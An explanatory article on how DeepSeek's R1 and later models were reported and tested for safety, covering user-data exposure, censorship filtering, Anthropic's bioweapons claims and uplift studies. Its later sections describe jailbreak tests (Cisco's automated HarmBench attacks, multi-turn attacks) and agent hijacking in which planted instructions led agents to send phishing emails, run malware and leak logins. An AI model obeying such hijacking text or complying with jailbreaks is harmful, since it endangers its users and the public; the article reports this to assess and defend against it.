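# TechCrunch's coverage of DeepSeek and safety concerns about Chinese frontier models

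## DeepSeek R1 and TechCrunch's reporting in early 2025

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng founded it in July 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded eight years earlier. On 20 January 2025 the company released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 did about as well as o1, a reasoning model that the American company OpenAI had released in full the month before, and anyone could download R1 for free. Within days, R1 had upset stock markets and drawn the White House's attention. Security companies, rival AI developers and governments then issued a series of warnings, which the American technology news site TechCrunch and other outlets reported. In the best known of these, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the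 AI company Anthropic, said DeepSeek had done worst of all the models Anthropic had put through its bioweapons test.

### The release and the reaction

DeepSeek published R1 with open weights, which are the numbers set during a model's training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware or retrain it to behave differently, and R1's MIT licence permits both, including for commercial use. *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* (Meyer, 2025), published in Fortune, explained that the full model is too large for a consumer laptop, so DeepSeek also released small models from the existing Qwen and Llama families that it had trained to imitate R1. Most people instead used DeepSeek's website or phone app, which runs on servers in China. "DeepSeek" in a headline of those weeks could therefore mean the app, the full R1, one of the small imitations or an older model, and a finding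 about one may not hold for the others.

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a general-purpose model from December 2024. The company said it had trained V3 on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips in some 55 days, for about $5.6 million. That figure covers only V3's final training run, not the earlier experiments or the further training that turned V3 into R1. It was still surprisingly low for a model close to the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), a paper written quickly that February, credited clever engineering and two known techniques: mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. In written answers to the U.S. Congress (2025), Anthropic said DeepSeek had probably obtained the chips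 before October 2023, when the United States tightened its export controls, which limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

The public first noticed DeepSeek through its app, which had been out since about 10 January. *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, a blog post from that time, quotes an estimate of some 300,000 downloads a day, about as many as Anthropic's chatbot Claude had drawn in the whole previous month. By Monday 27 January it was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day, cutting the company's value by about $593 billion. Investors sold because, as Fortune (2025) put it at the time, the huge sums going into AI hardware looked harder to justify if a strong model needed so few chips. So did export controls meant to prevent this kind of breakthrough. Six days earlier, OpenAI and its partners had announced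 Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure.

Washington reacted almost as fast, and President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call. According to *China's DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation* (Meyer, 2025), the White House press secretary said on Tuesday 28 January that the National Security Council was looking into DeepSeek, and the Navy told its members to avoid the service. Meyer also notes that a week before, the administration had scrapped the Biden-era rules that required American developers to tell the government about new models before release.

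### What TechCrunch reported, and where it came from

Michael Arrington and Keith Teare started TechCrunch in 2005, and it became known for covering startups. Yahoo sold it to Regent, a private equity firm, in March 2025. The January and February articles on DeepSeek all appeared before the sale, so the sale can't explain any slant they may have had.

TechCrunch's launch story, *DeepSeek claims its 'reasoning' model beats OpenAI's o1 on certain benchmarks*, was careful to present R1's scores as DeepSeek's claim in both the headline and the opening sentence. The benchmarks were AIME and MATH-500, which test mathematics, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming. The story wrongly described AIME as a benchmark that uses other models to judge the answers. AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number. The error is small and easy to make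 when reporting from a company's table of results on launch day. The story told readers what DeepSeek said it had achieved and where to download the model to check, but establishing whether R1 matched o1 required tests by others.

TechCrunch did some reporting of its own for a feature on the mood in Silicon Valley. The feature survives in a repost by Funder Intel, *How DeepSeek changed Silicon Valley's AI landscape*. TechCrunch interviewed Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the AI infrastructure startup Anyscale, who said he would not be surprised if many AI labs had set up war rooms. The quotation is first-hand, but it is weak evidence about the labs because Nishihara was guessing from outside.

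On 30 January, Charles Rollet reported for TechCrunch that the Pentagon was scrambling to block DeepSeek after employees had connected to Chinese servers. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, included the story in that week's reading list. The facts came from Bloomberg. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Staff Used DeepSeek’s Chatbot for Days Before Block* (2025) cites an unnamed defence official who said that staff had used the chatbot on their work computers for at least two days. The official and a second unnamed person said that the agency in charge of the Pentagon's networks moved to cut off access late on the Tuesday.

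The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, republished Bloomberg's text as *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025). Ukrainska Pravda's *The Pentagon started blocking DeepSeek* (2025) retold the story with credit to TechCrunch, two steps away from the officials. All four versions relied on the same two people, and on only one of them for the length of time, though a reader who saw all four might have thought the story was well confirmed. According to Ukrainska Pravda's summary, TechCrunch also reported that DeepSeek's published terms put user data on Chinese servers and under Chinese law, which readers could check for themselves.

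None of the versions gave the number of employees involved. According to the Star's copy, Pentagon technicians were still working out how much staff had used the system directly through a web browser. In February, Senator Ted Budd (2025) wrote to the Pentagon's chief information officer to ask how many people had connected and whether the department had removed the app from its devices. He set a deadline of 4 March for a reply.

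On 3 February, according to the aggregator entry Best of AI's *DeepSeek* (2025), TechCrunch published a list of the countries and agencies that had banned the company's technology. The list is useful, and most of its entries rest on public announcements that anyone can look up. Channel8's *List of Countries and U.S. Entities That Have Banned DeepSeek*, which cites TechCrunch, makes the looser claim that "hundreds" of companies and government bodies have banned DeepSeek. The number probably came from a 30 January Bloomberg headline about hundreds of companies restricting DeepSeek. If so, the government bodies were added later.

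The bioweapons story, published later in February, combined a podcast remark by Amodei with a result from the security blog of the networking company Cisco, whose researchers had found that R1 blocked none of the harmful prompts they tried. These are relayed claims too, but they differ in how far a reader can check them. Amodei gave no scores to check, so his remark is evidence only of what he presumably believed. A company blog usually describes its method, so a sceptical reader can follow the link and see which prompts the researchers used and how they counted a failure. The company also tends to sell protection against the problem it describes, which is a reason to read the method closely but not much of a reason to assume that the result is false.

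### User data, censorship and the early bans

This coverage raised three kinds of concern, and different evidence bears on each. One kind was about where users' data went and which answers the app withheld from them.

Other concerns were about misuse and whether R1 had adequate safeguards, meaning training or filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Testers measure a model's refusal rate, the share of harmful requests it declines. They also try jailbreaks, inputs designed to get around the safeguards, and report an attack success rate, the share of tested requests for which the jailbreak worked. Neither figure measures uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with a search engine and textbooks.

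The remaining worries were about competition between the United States and China, including whether export controls had failed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, later considered both misuse and competition when it examined DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's clearest failure to protect user data was leaving a database open to the internet. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found it within minutes of starting to look, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds*. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chat histories and secret keys, and anyone who found it could take full control of it without a password. DeepSeek secured it before Wiz published its findings. The exposure is good evidence that a young company that had grown very quickly was careless,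 but it has no bearing on whether the Chinese state was reading people's chats, which was the fear behind most of the bans.

That fear rested on the law and on the company's privacy policy, under which DeepSeek stores user data in China and complies with government requests for it. Firmer evidence came from South Korea's data protection regulator, which found in February that the app had passed user data to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and in April that DeepSeek had sent personal information on more than a million South Koreans to China without their consent. All of this applies only to the hosted service, since someone who runs the downloaded weights on their own computer sends no data to DeepSeek.

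Censorship also varied between versions of DeepSeek. When Meyer asked the app about Tiananmen Square, it began to display an account of the 1989 massacre, then deleted the text and replaced it with a stock refusal. It did the same with questions about the Uyghurs. The model had plainly produced the answer, so a separate filter seems to have removed it. One of the small imitations, running on a laptop, answered both questions, though it would not discuss whether Xi Jinping had done anything bad. The comparison is only suggestive, because the laptop model was different and much smaller, and some people who ran the full R1 themselves still got answers that followed the party line.

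An audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that DeepSeek's chatbot gave a wrong answer or no answer 83% of the time on news topics, as Meyer reported. The chatbot's training data apparently stopped in October 2023, so outdated information explains part of that figure. It ranked tenth of eleven chatbots, and the other ten were all Western, so at least one Western chatbot did no better. More tellingly, for three of the ten false stories in the audit, DeepSeek volunteered the Chinese government's position when nobody had asked about China.

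Governments began restricting DeepSeek before these questions were resolved. Italy's privacy regulator blocked the app nationwide at the end of January. Fortune (2025) reported that by 6 February Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had barred it from some or all government devices, and that NASA had joined the US Navy in keeping its staff off the chatbot. South Korea halted new downloads later that month. The US still had no ban across the federal government, but New York, North Carolina, Texas and Virginia had banned DeepSeek on state-owned devices, according to GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*.

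Most of these bans were precautions for official devices, which governments can impose with little proof, so they should not be counted as separate findings of harm. When the Dutch government barred its civil servants from the app in July, it cited a general policy on countries with offensive cyber programmes, according to Insurance Journal (2026), a judgement about China more than about DeepSeek. Regulators who dealt with the company directly sometimes won concessions. Italy's antitrust authority had opened a separate case over DeepSeek's failure to warn users about false information, and by January 2026 had closed it in return for binding commitments.

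Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) found that DeepSeek's privacy policy still provided for storing data in China that March. By then Congress had ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their devices, with exceptions for purposes such as research and evaluation.

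## Amodei's claim about the bioweapons test

Amodei made the remark in February 2025, in an interview with Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about China and technology. Near the end of the conversation, which was mostly about export controls, Schneider asked whether Amodei had anything to say to DeepSeek. Amodei said its engineers seemed talented and should take the risks of AI seriously. He then brought up Anthropic's national security evaluations, which test whether a model can produce information about bioweapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing such information.

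Amodei immediately added that he did not think today's models were "literally dangerous" in this way, but thought they might be "later this year, perhaps next year".

Amodei did not say which of DeepSeek's models Anthropic had tested or how many questions it had asked, and he gave no scores, so his claim is hard to check. A few weeks later, in a letter to the White House's science and technology office on 6 March, Anthropic (2025) named R1 and wrote that it had answered "most" questions about biological weaponization, even when the person asking was clearly malicious. That is a weaker claim than Amodei's "absolutely no blocks". He was speaking off the cuff, so he may just have overstated the result.

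### Willingness to answer and uplift

"Worst on a bioweapons test" could mean that a model is the most willing to answer dangerous questions or that it gives the most dangerous answers. Amodei's description of the test suggests the second meaning, since it concerns information that is hard to find elsewhere, but he ranked DeepSeek last because of its willingness to answer. A model can do badly on one of these measures and well on the other. If it never refuses but knows only what is in textbooks, it gives an attacker very little help. A model with expert knowledge could help a lot even if it refuses half the time, because the attacker can keep rephrasing the question.

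Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, testified before a House committee on competition with China in June 2025. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) reports scores on a group of evaluations about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens. DeepSeek's original R1 scored about 17 out of 100, and R1-0528, an update released in late May, scored about 22. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, released that February, scored about 50, and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May, scored over 80.

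Both versions of R1 scored less than half as much as Sonnet 3.7, which, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), did not need the company's stricter safeguards against weapons misuse. However, on the hardest questions in one evaluation about weaponization, R1 did better than the newest Claude models, and all of them did better than human experts. Clark gave no scores for those questions and did not say whether Claude had lost points by refusing to answer.

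To test the models' willingness to answer, Anthropic used 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization that specialists had rated as concerning. R1-0528 refused four (17%), while two Claude 4 models refused 13 (54%) and 12 (50%).

With only 24 questions, each of these percentages is rough. If the questions are a fair sample of the dangerous ones someone might ask on the subject, the 95% interval (the range of true refusal rates that fit the result reasonably well) is about 7–36% for four refusals and 35–72% for 13. The two ranges overlap slightly, but the difference is still unlikely to be chance. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, two models equally inclined to refuse would show a gap at least as wide as four against 13 only about 1.5% of the time, and one at least as wide as four against 12 about 3% of the time.

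So R1-0528 was very probably more willing to answer than Claude, but the Claude models also answered about half of the questions. Clark wrote that R1-0528 fell well below an "expected 50% refusal threshold" for such content, but he didn't explain where the threshold came from. One of Anthropic's own models refused exactly 50% of the questions.

After the hearing, Representative Haley Stevens sent Clark a written question that assumed American models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". Clark repeated the figures of 4, 13 and 12 in his reply that September, *Questions for the Record* (2025), but did not address the premise. A model that refuses 12 or 13 out of 24 questions is not refusing consistently. Claude's users might have met more refusals than the test recorded, because Anthropic also runs separate filters around its most capable models, and Clark did not say whether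 the test included them.

In the same reply, Clark wrote that the R1 models had no capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks". That agrees with the low scores in his June testimony and with the statement in the March letter that R1 showed no direct national security capabilities. None of the refusal figures confirm Amodei's original remark, because they are for a version of R1 that did not exist in February. Anthropic has given no figures for the first version, only words such as "most" and "rarely".

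### Anthropic's stake in the finding

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek. Amodei argued for tighter chip controls in the same interview, and the March letter combined the finding about R1 with a request for such controls. Steven Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, wrote on the legal site Lawfare that Anthropic "obviously has some incentive" to call a rival's model unsafe (*Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, 2025). He still thought the warning worth taking seriously, but he was relying on Anthropic's account, so his article doesn't count as a second test.

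Anthropic told Congress that R1 scored poorly and posed no materially new risk, and that Claude answered about half of the dangerous questions. Anthropic's incentive could explain exaggeration about R1, but not these statements, which weaken its own case. They are probably the most trustworthy part of what it published.

Anthropic's executives were less careful when they spoke than when they wrote. At the June hearing, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi showed that DeepSeek would write a blog post promoting anorexia and that Claude would not. In the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), Clark replies that DeepSeek tests for alignment with Communist Party doctrine and "does not do safety interventions beyond that". In his written testimony, he said only that party doctrine was the "main area" where Anthropic saw evidence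 of intervention. The four refusals in 24 also suggest that DeepSeek did some safety work, although a model can learn to refuse some requests from its training text without the company intending it.

Evidence from outside Anthropic supports the narrower claim that DeepSeek's models refuse too few harmful requests. Cisco and CAISI found something similar with other kinds of harmful requests. The best later comparison on biology is the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models. The report compares 13 open models on 398 high-risk biology requests that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote for models to refuse. A reply counted as a refusal if the model declined or gave only general background.

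None of the Chinese models in the comparison, including the three DeepSeek V4 models, refused more than 35.9% of the questions, and neither did Nemotron 3 Ultra from the American company Nvidia. The three models that did better were all American and refused between 61% and 77%. Reflection AI's own model came second, which is a reason for some caution, but the company did not write the questions. If the results are right, by late 2026 neither DeepSeek nor most other developers of open models had fixed the problem Amodei complained of.

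### Whether the forecast came true

Amodei forecast that models might become dangerous in this way by about the end of 2026. His forecast is hard to score because he said "might" and gave no threshold. Anthropic's own actions are the first evidence to check it against.

In May 2025, about three months after the interview, the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter rules that it calls AI Safety Level 3. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, automated filters scan the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters are designed to stop long, step-by-step assistance, not to catch single facts that anyone could look up. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights from theft.

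Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed these measures. It later explained that the model had done well enough on its evaluations that the company could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training. This gives the forecast some support, but much less than a finding that the model provides such uplift.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed what eight developers had published about these evaluations. Models had quickly reached top scores on most of the public question sets, including some meant to capture practical lab skills. Developers described many of their private tests too vaguely for outsiders to interpret. One of Anthropic's thresholds for Opus 4 was a fivefold improvement on a baseline of 25%, which would be 125%, and the company did not say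 whether its scale went that high. The tests also largely left out hands-on skill and access to a laboratory, which sceptics consider the real obstacles.

Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to build bioweapons. But they thought Anthropic's precaution was "largely justified", since the tests could not rule this out either. They also pointed out that a low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory, while one that can might or might not be. By that reasoning, R1's scores of 17 and 22 are fairly good evidence that it was not dangerous in early 2025, but Claude Sonnet 4's score of over 80 doesn't settle whether it was. As far as Ho and Berg could find, DeepSeek had published nothing about whether it ran such tests.

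*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of experiment that Ho and Berg thought was missing. In the summer of 2025, researchers at Active Site, an organisation in Massachusetts, had 153 people with little laboratory experience spend eight weeks in a real lab on tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. They randomly assigned participants to have either internet access alone or internet access plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers used versions without safety filters, so the trial comes close to measuring uplift apart from the effect of those filters.

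Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The chatbot group got further through the intermediate steps and succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full group. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that a chatbot made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, meaning less likely to succeed, to 2.62 times.

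Tests done on a computer have had very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to chatbots raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% on questions and coding problems in biology. Knowing the right answer is evidently a different skill from doing the lab work, and chatbots in 2025 helped much more with answers than with lab work.

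In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The laboratory trial can't exclude a doubling, but it makes a tripling look unlikely, at least for novices doing physical work. Ho and Berg had noted that Anthropic's trial for Opus 4 was text-based, which may account for much of the difference. Amodei also thought that models were by then approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a science degree in another field through the whole process. By his account, the danger he had forecast was close but had not clearly arrived.

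*AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, published by The New York Times in April 2026, reported the same failing in American chatbots. Scientists shared more than a dozen conversations with the newspaper in which chatbots had given advice on making or spreading biological weapons. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied examples from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Claude. An AI company had hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test an unreleased chatbot. He said it planned an attack in detail and answered questions he had not thought to ask, and he thought the safeguards the company added afterwards were insufficient. When reporters asked Claude about one agricultural threat, it refused to answer and suggested switching to an older version, which answered.

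These cases show that safeguards on American models had gaps a year after Amodei criticised DeepSeek for having none. They don't show how much the answers would help. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic told The New York Times that the conversations lacked the detail a person would need to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, argued that a model can produce plausible text without giving anyone what they need to act. This is a fair defence of Claude and applies equally to R1. Some outside experts who read the transcripts were less reassured. They worried mainly about trained biologists, who could already do the laboratory work and might use a chatbot to refine a plan.

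In his 2025 article, Adler asked what would happen when someone released an open model as capable as Claude Opus 4 but without its safeguards. By November 2026, open models were strong, at least on tests. In Reflection AI's comparison, all 13 scored at least 48% on practical questions about dangerous human pathogens, where 31% was enough to beat the typical expert. The 13 included DeepSeek's V4 models, which had refusal rates of 35.9% or less.

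Reflection AI also ran a small trial in which ten people with no scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan using Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that also refused few of the high-risk requests. Eight scored zero, and one scored 56 points, about 85% of the group's total. The trial had no group working without AI, so the model's contribution to that person's score is unknown.

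## What the jailbreak tests measured

Amodei complained that DeepSeek's model did not refuse dangerous questions. The Cisco test that TechCrunch reported in the same article instead measured how well the safeguards of R1 and five other models withstood deliberate attempts to break them. Cisco published the result on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release. The researchers came from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, an AI security company that Cisco had bought the year before.

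### Cisco's test of R1

The researchers took their requests from HarmBench, a public collection that many groups use to compare models' safeguards. It has 400 requests in seven categories, which SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists as cybercrime, misinformation, chemical weapons, copyright violations, harassment, illegal activities and general harm. The researchers chose 50 requests at random and used a program to search for a jailbreak for each one. They set every model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to 0 to make the results easier to reproduce. Software then judged whether the model had refused, and people checked the jailbreaks the software found.

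Cisco counted success per request, so a model that complied only after many attempts would score the same as one that complied on the first. An "affirmative answer" counted as a success, so the tests measured whether the model complied, not whether its answer was correct or useful to a criminal.

The last column of the table gives the 95% interval for each model's rate across all of HarmBench.

| Model | Developer | Requests jailbroken, out of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
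|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 48 | 96% | 87–99% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 43 | 86% | 74–93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 32 | 64% | 50–76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 18 | 36% | 24–50% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 13 | 26% | 16–40% |

Fifty requests are plenty to show that R1 was easier to jailbreak than o1-preview or Claude, but too few to distinguish it from Llama. By Fisher's exact test, two equally vulnerable models would differ by at least two requests, as R1 and Llama did, about half the time. R1 was probably worse than GPT-4o, since their gap of seven requests would occur by chance only 1–2% of the time. These calculations account only for chance in the selection of the 50 requests, and another attack program might have ranked the models differently.

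*Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025), Fortune's report on the test, compared R1 only with o1-preview and did not mention that a leading American model had failed on 48 of the 50 requests. CX Today's *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its “Safety and Security”* did point out that R1 was not considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o.

DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice-president responsible for AI products, defended the narrower comparison in Wired's *DeepSeek’s safety guardrails failed every test researchers threw at its AI chatbot*, arguing that o1 was the best model to compare with R1 because both are reasoning models. That makes sense if the question is whether a reasoning model can have working safeguards. For a company choosing between models, Llama's 96% matters just as much, and o1-preview is also the comparison that makes R1 look worst.

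TechCrunch put Cisco's figures and Amodei's remark in one article, which caused some confusion. On one online forum, a reader mistook Cisco's percentages for results from Anthropic's bioweapons test. The mistake was understandable, but it made Amodei's claim seem more precise than it was. Another reader explained that the percentages came from a separate test covering many kinds of harm and that Amodei had given no figures. The first reader then corrected the comment. The second reader added that R1, Llama and GPT-4o had done equally badly on Cisco's chemical and biological requests. Cisco's 50 requests covered six categories, so probably only about eight were of this kind, too few to show much.

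Other testers reached similar conclusions about R1 around the same time. According to Tech Monitor, The Wall Street Journal found that R1 rejected direct requests for harmful content, but simple jailbreaks got it to write a plan for a bioweapon attack and a social media campaign encouraging teenagers to harm themselves. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said it jailbroke R1 much faster than other models and obtained detailed instructions for making a Molotov cocktail.

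So R1 did have safeguards, and Cisco's claim that it "failed to block a single harmful prompt" is true only of requests that came with an attack. Cisco's post also recommended that businesses buy third-party safeguards and mentioned its own product, AI Defense, which uses a similar testing method. The best reason to believe the result despite Cisco's commercial interest is that DeepSeek, which had an interest in showing that its model was safe, later got a similar one.

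### DeepSeek's own evaluation

DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of R1 in a later version of its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Some of the scores date from April 2025, so the company did at least part of the evaluation after the warnings appeared.

The evaluation covers both the bare R1 model, which people get when they download the weights, and DeepSeek's hosted service, which adds a filter that DeepSeek calls a risk control system. The filter compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3 with eleven safety standards, and V3 checks whether the answer breaks any of them. The service can then withdraw the answer.

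One of the standards is compliance with local policies, laws and regulations. Meyer saw the app delete an answer about Tiananmen Square, which is consistent with that standard. The same system can therefore remove both bomb-making instructions and politically sensitive history.

Without the filter, R1 had a safety score of 35% on HarmBench and V3 had 67%, compared with 73% for GPT-4o and 84% for o1. With the filter, R1 scored 89%, because DeepSeek counted every answer the filter blocked as safe. R1 shows its reasoning before it answers, and when DeepSeek hid that reasoning from the graders, the unfiltered score rose from 35% to 58%. In many cases, then, the harmful material was only in the reasoning.

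DeepSeek attributed R1's poor HarmBench result to requests involving intellectual property, such as song lyrics, and wrote that R1 was consistently strong on other kinds of harm. The results of its own test seem to contradict the second claim. DeepSeek wrote 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and had a version of GPT-4o judge the answers. Without filtering, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of the questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, more than any other model in the comparison. DeepSeek described R1 as performing "exceptionally well" in this area, which is fair only for the filtered service, which gave unsafe answers 6.6% of the time.

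For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek combined its questions with attacks drawn at random from a collection of 2,232. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Model | Direct questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1, bare | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| V3, bare | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
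| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

The 85.9% for R1 without a filter is close to Cisco's 100%. The difference is unsurprising because Cisco's program kept looking for a jailbreak that worked, while DeepSeek assigned its attacks at random. Cisco did not state how it ran R1, but a result so far from 4.3% suggests that no such filter was active.

DeepSeek concluded that the bare R1 was moderately safe, comparable to GPT-4o. That is about right for direct questions but badly wrong for jailbreaks, where R1 gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often as GPT-4o.

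With the filter, R1 was safer against jailbreak prompts than against direct questions, presumably because the jailbreaks were easy to recognise. The service rejected 87.3% of the jailbreak prompts. That is a good result against a fixed collection of attacks, though someone who could study the filter and adapt to it would probably get past it more often. The filter also doesn't cover copies of the model that people run themselves. DeepSeek advised developers to add a similar filter, but someone who wants harmful answers has no reason to install one.

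The comparison with American models is a little unfair to DeepSeek, since the figures for GPT-4o, Claude and o1 include whatever filters their developers use. But a missing filter can't fully explain R1's results, because V3 without a filter and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, another open-weight model, resisted the jailbreaks far better.

### Whether cheap training weakened R1's safeguards

Cisco thought DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The methods it named were reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought reasoning (in which a model writes out its steps) and distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one).

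Distillation probably didn't cause R1's failures, because R1 was the large model that the small ones imitated. OpenAI's o1-preview also reasons in steps and had the best result in Cisco's test, so a model can reason this way and still have good safeguards. Models with expensive training can also fail. Meta and OpenAI had much larger budgets than the one DeepSeek claimed, but Cisco jailbroke Llama on 96% of requests and GPT-4o on 86%.

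A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek did too little safety training. TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking* quotes a similar remark by Sampath to Wired, in which he suggested that the investment had perhaps not gone into working out what safeguards the model needed.

DeepSeek did give R1 some safety training. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, it collected answers to 106,000 prompts, labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, and used them to train a second model that rewarded R1 for safe answers. But it applied its rewards for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because it had found that with more steps R1 might learn to exploit flaws in the reward instead of improving.

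One piece of evidence supports Cisco's suggestion. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study of the model, found some signs that R1 was substantially less safe than V3 and asked whether training for reasoning was responsible. DeepSeek's jailbreak results show a similar gap, with 85.9% unsafe answers for R1 and 36.4% for V3. If DeepSeek had made R1 by teaching the finished V3 to reason, this gap would be good evidence that the reasoning training had damaged V3's safeguards.

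But DeepSeek started R1 from V3's base model, before the further training that made V3 a usable chatbot, so R1 may never have had V3's safeguards to lose. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give two copies of the same model the same safety training and teach only one of them to reason. Until someone does that, too little safety training is the likelier explanation, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* also called R1's vulnerability unsurprising for that reason.

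The results don't support the idea that DeepSeek's model failed because it is Chinese. Techzine's *DeepSeek is unsafe and it's got nothing to do with China* made this point soon after Cisco's test, citing Llama's similar failure. Qwen2.5 is a better example, because it is a Chinese open-weight model that did about as well as GPT-4o in DeepSeek's jailbreak test. Cisco later tested eight open-weight models from American, Chinese and European developers with attacks spread over several messages. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* gives attack success rates from about 26%, for a small Google model, to about 93%.

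### The US government's test

In September 2025, CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, an announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reports that R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

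CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. Unlike a jailbreak, in which the user seeks the harmful answer, hijacking makes the user the victim. The hijacking result probably matters more to a business thinking of building on DeepSeek.

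The announcement was openly political. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had to evaluate Chinese frontier models under President Trump's AI Action Plan. Its comparison left out Llama, the American model that had done almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test. Comparing four strong American models with three Chinese ones can show that DeepSeek was behind the leaders, but not that foreign models as a group are unsafe.

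The 94% figure is still credible. It is in line with DeepSeek's measurements of the original R1 and suggests that the May 2025 update had not fixed the problem.

Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, notes that CAISI used downloaded weights instead of the developers' own services, so DeepSeek's filter played no part. CAISI can't have done this with GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, whose weights are not public, so their developers' filters may have helped them. Ticong reports that the American models complied with 5–12% of the harmful requests. If that range includes gpt-oss, whose weights are public, then an open model could resist the same jailbreaks without a filter, and DeepSeek's result was not an unavoidable consequence of publishing weights.

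### Tests of newer models

CAISI's 2026 evaluation for NIST placed DeepSeek's V4 models about eight months behind the leading American models. The V4 models refuse more requests than R1 did. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that when the research organisation FAR.AI tested V4 Pro in May 2026, the model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but its safeguards failed in 98–100% of jailbreak attacks.

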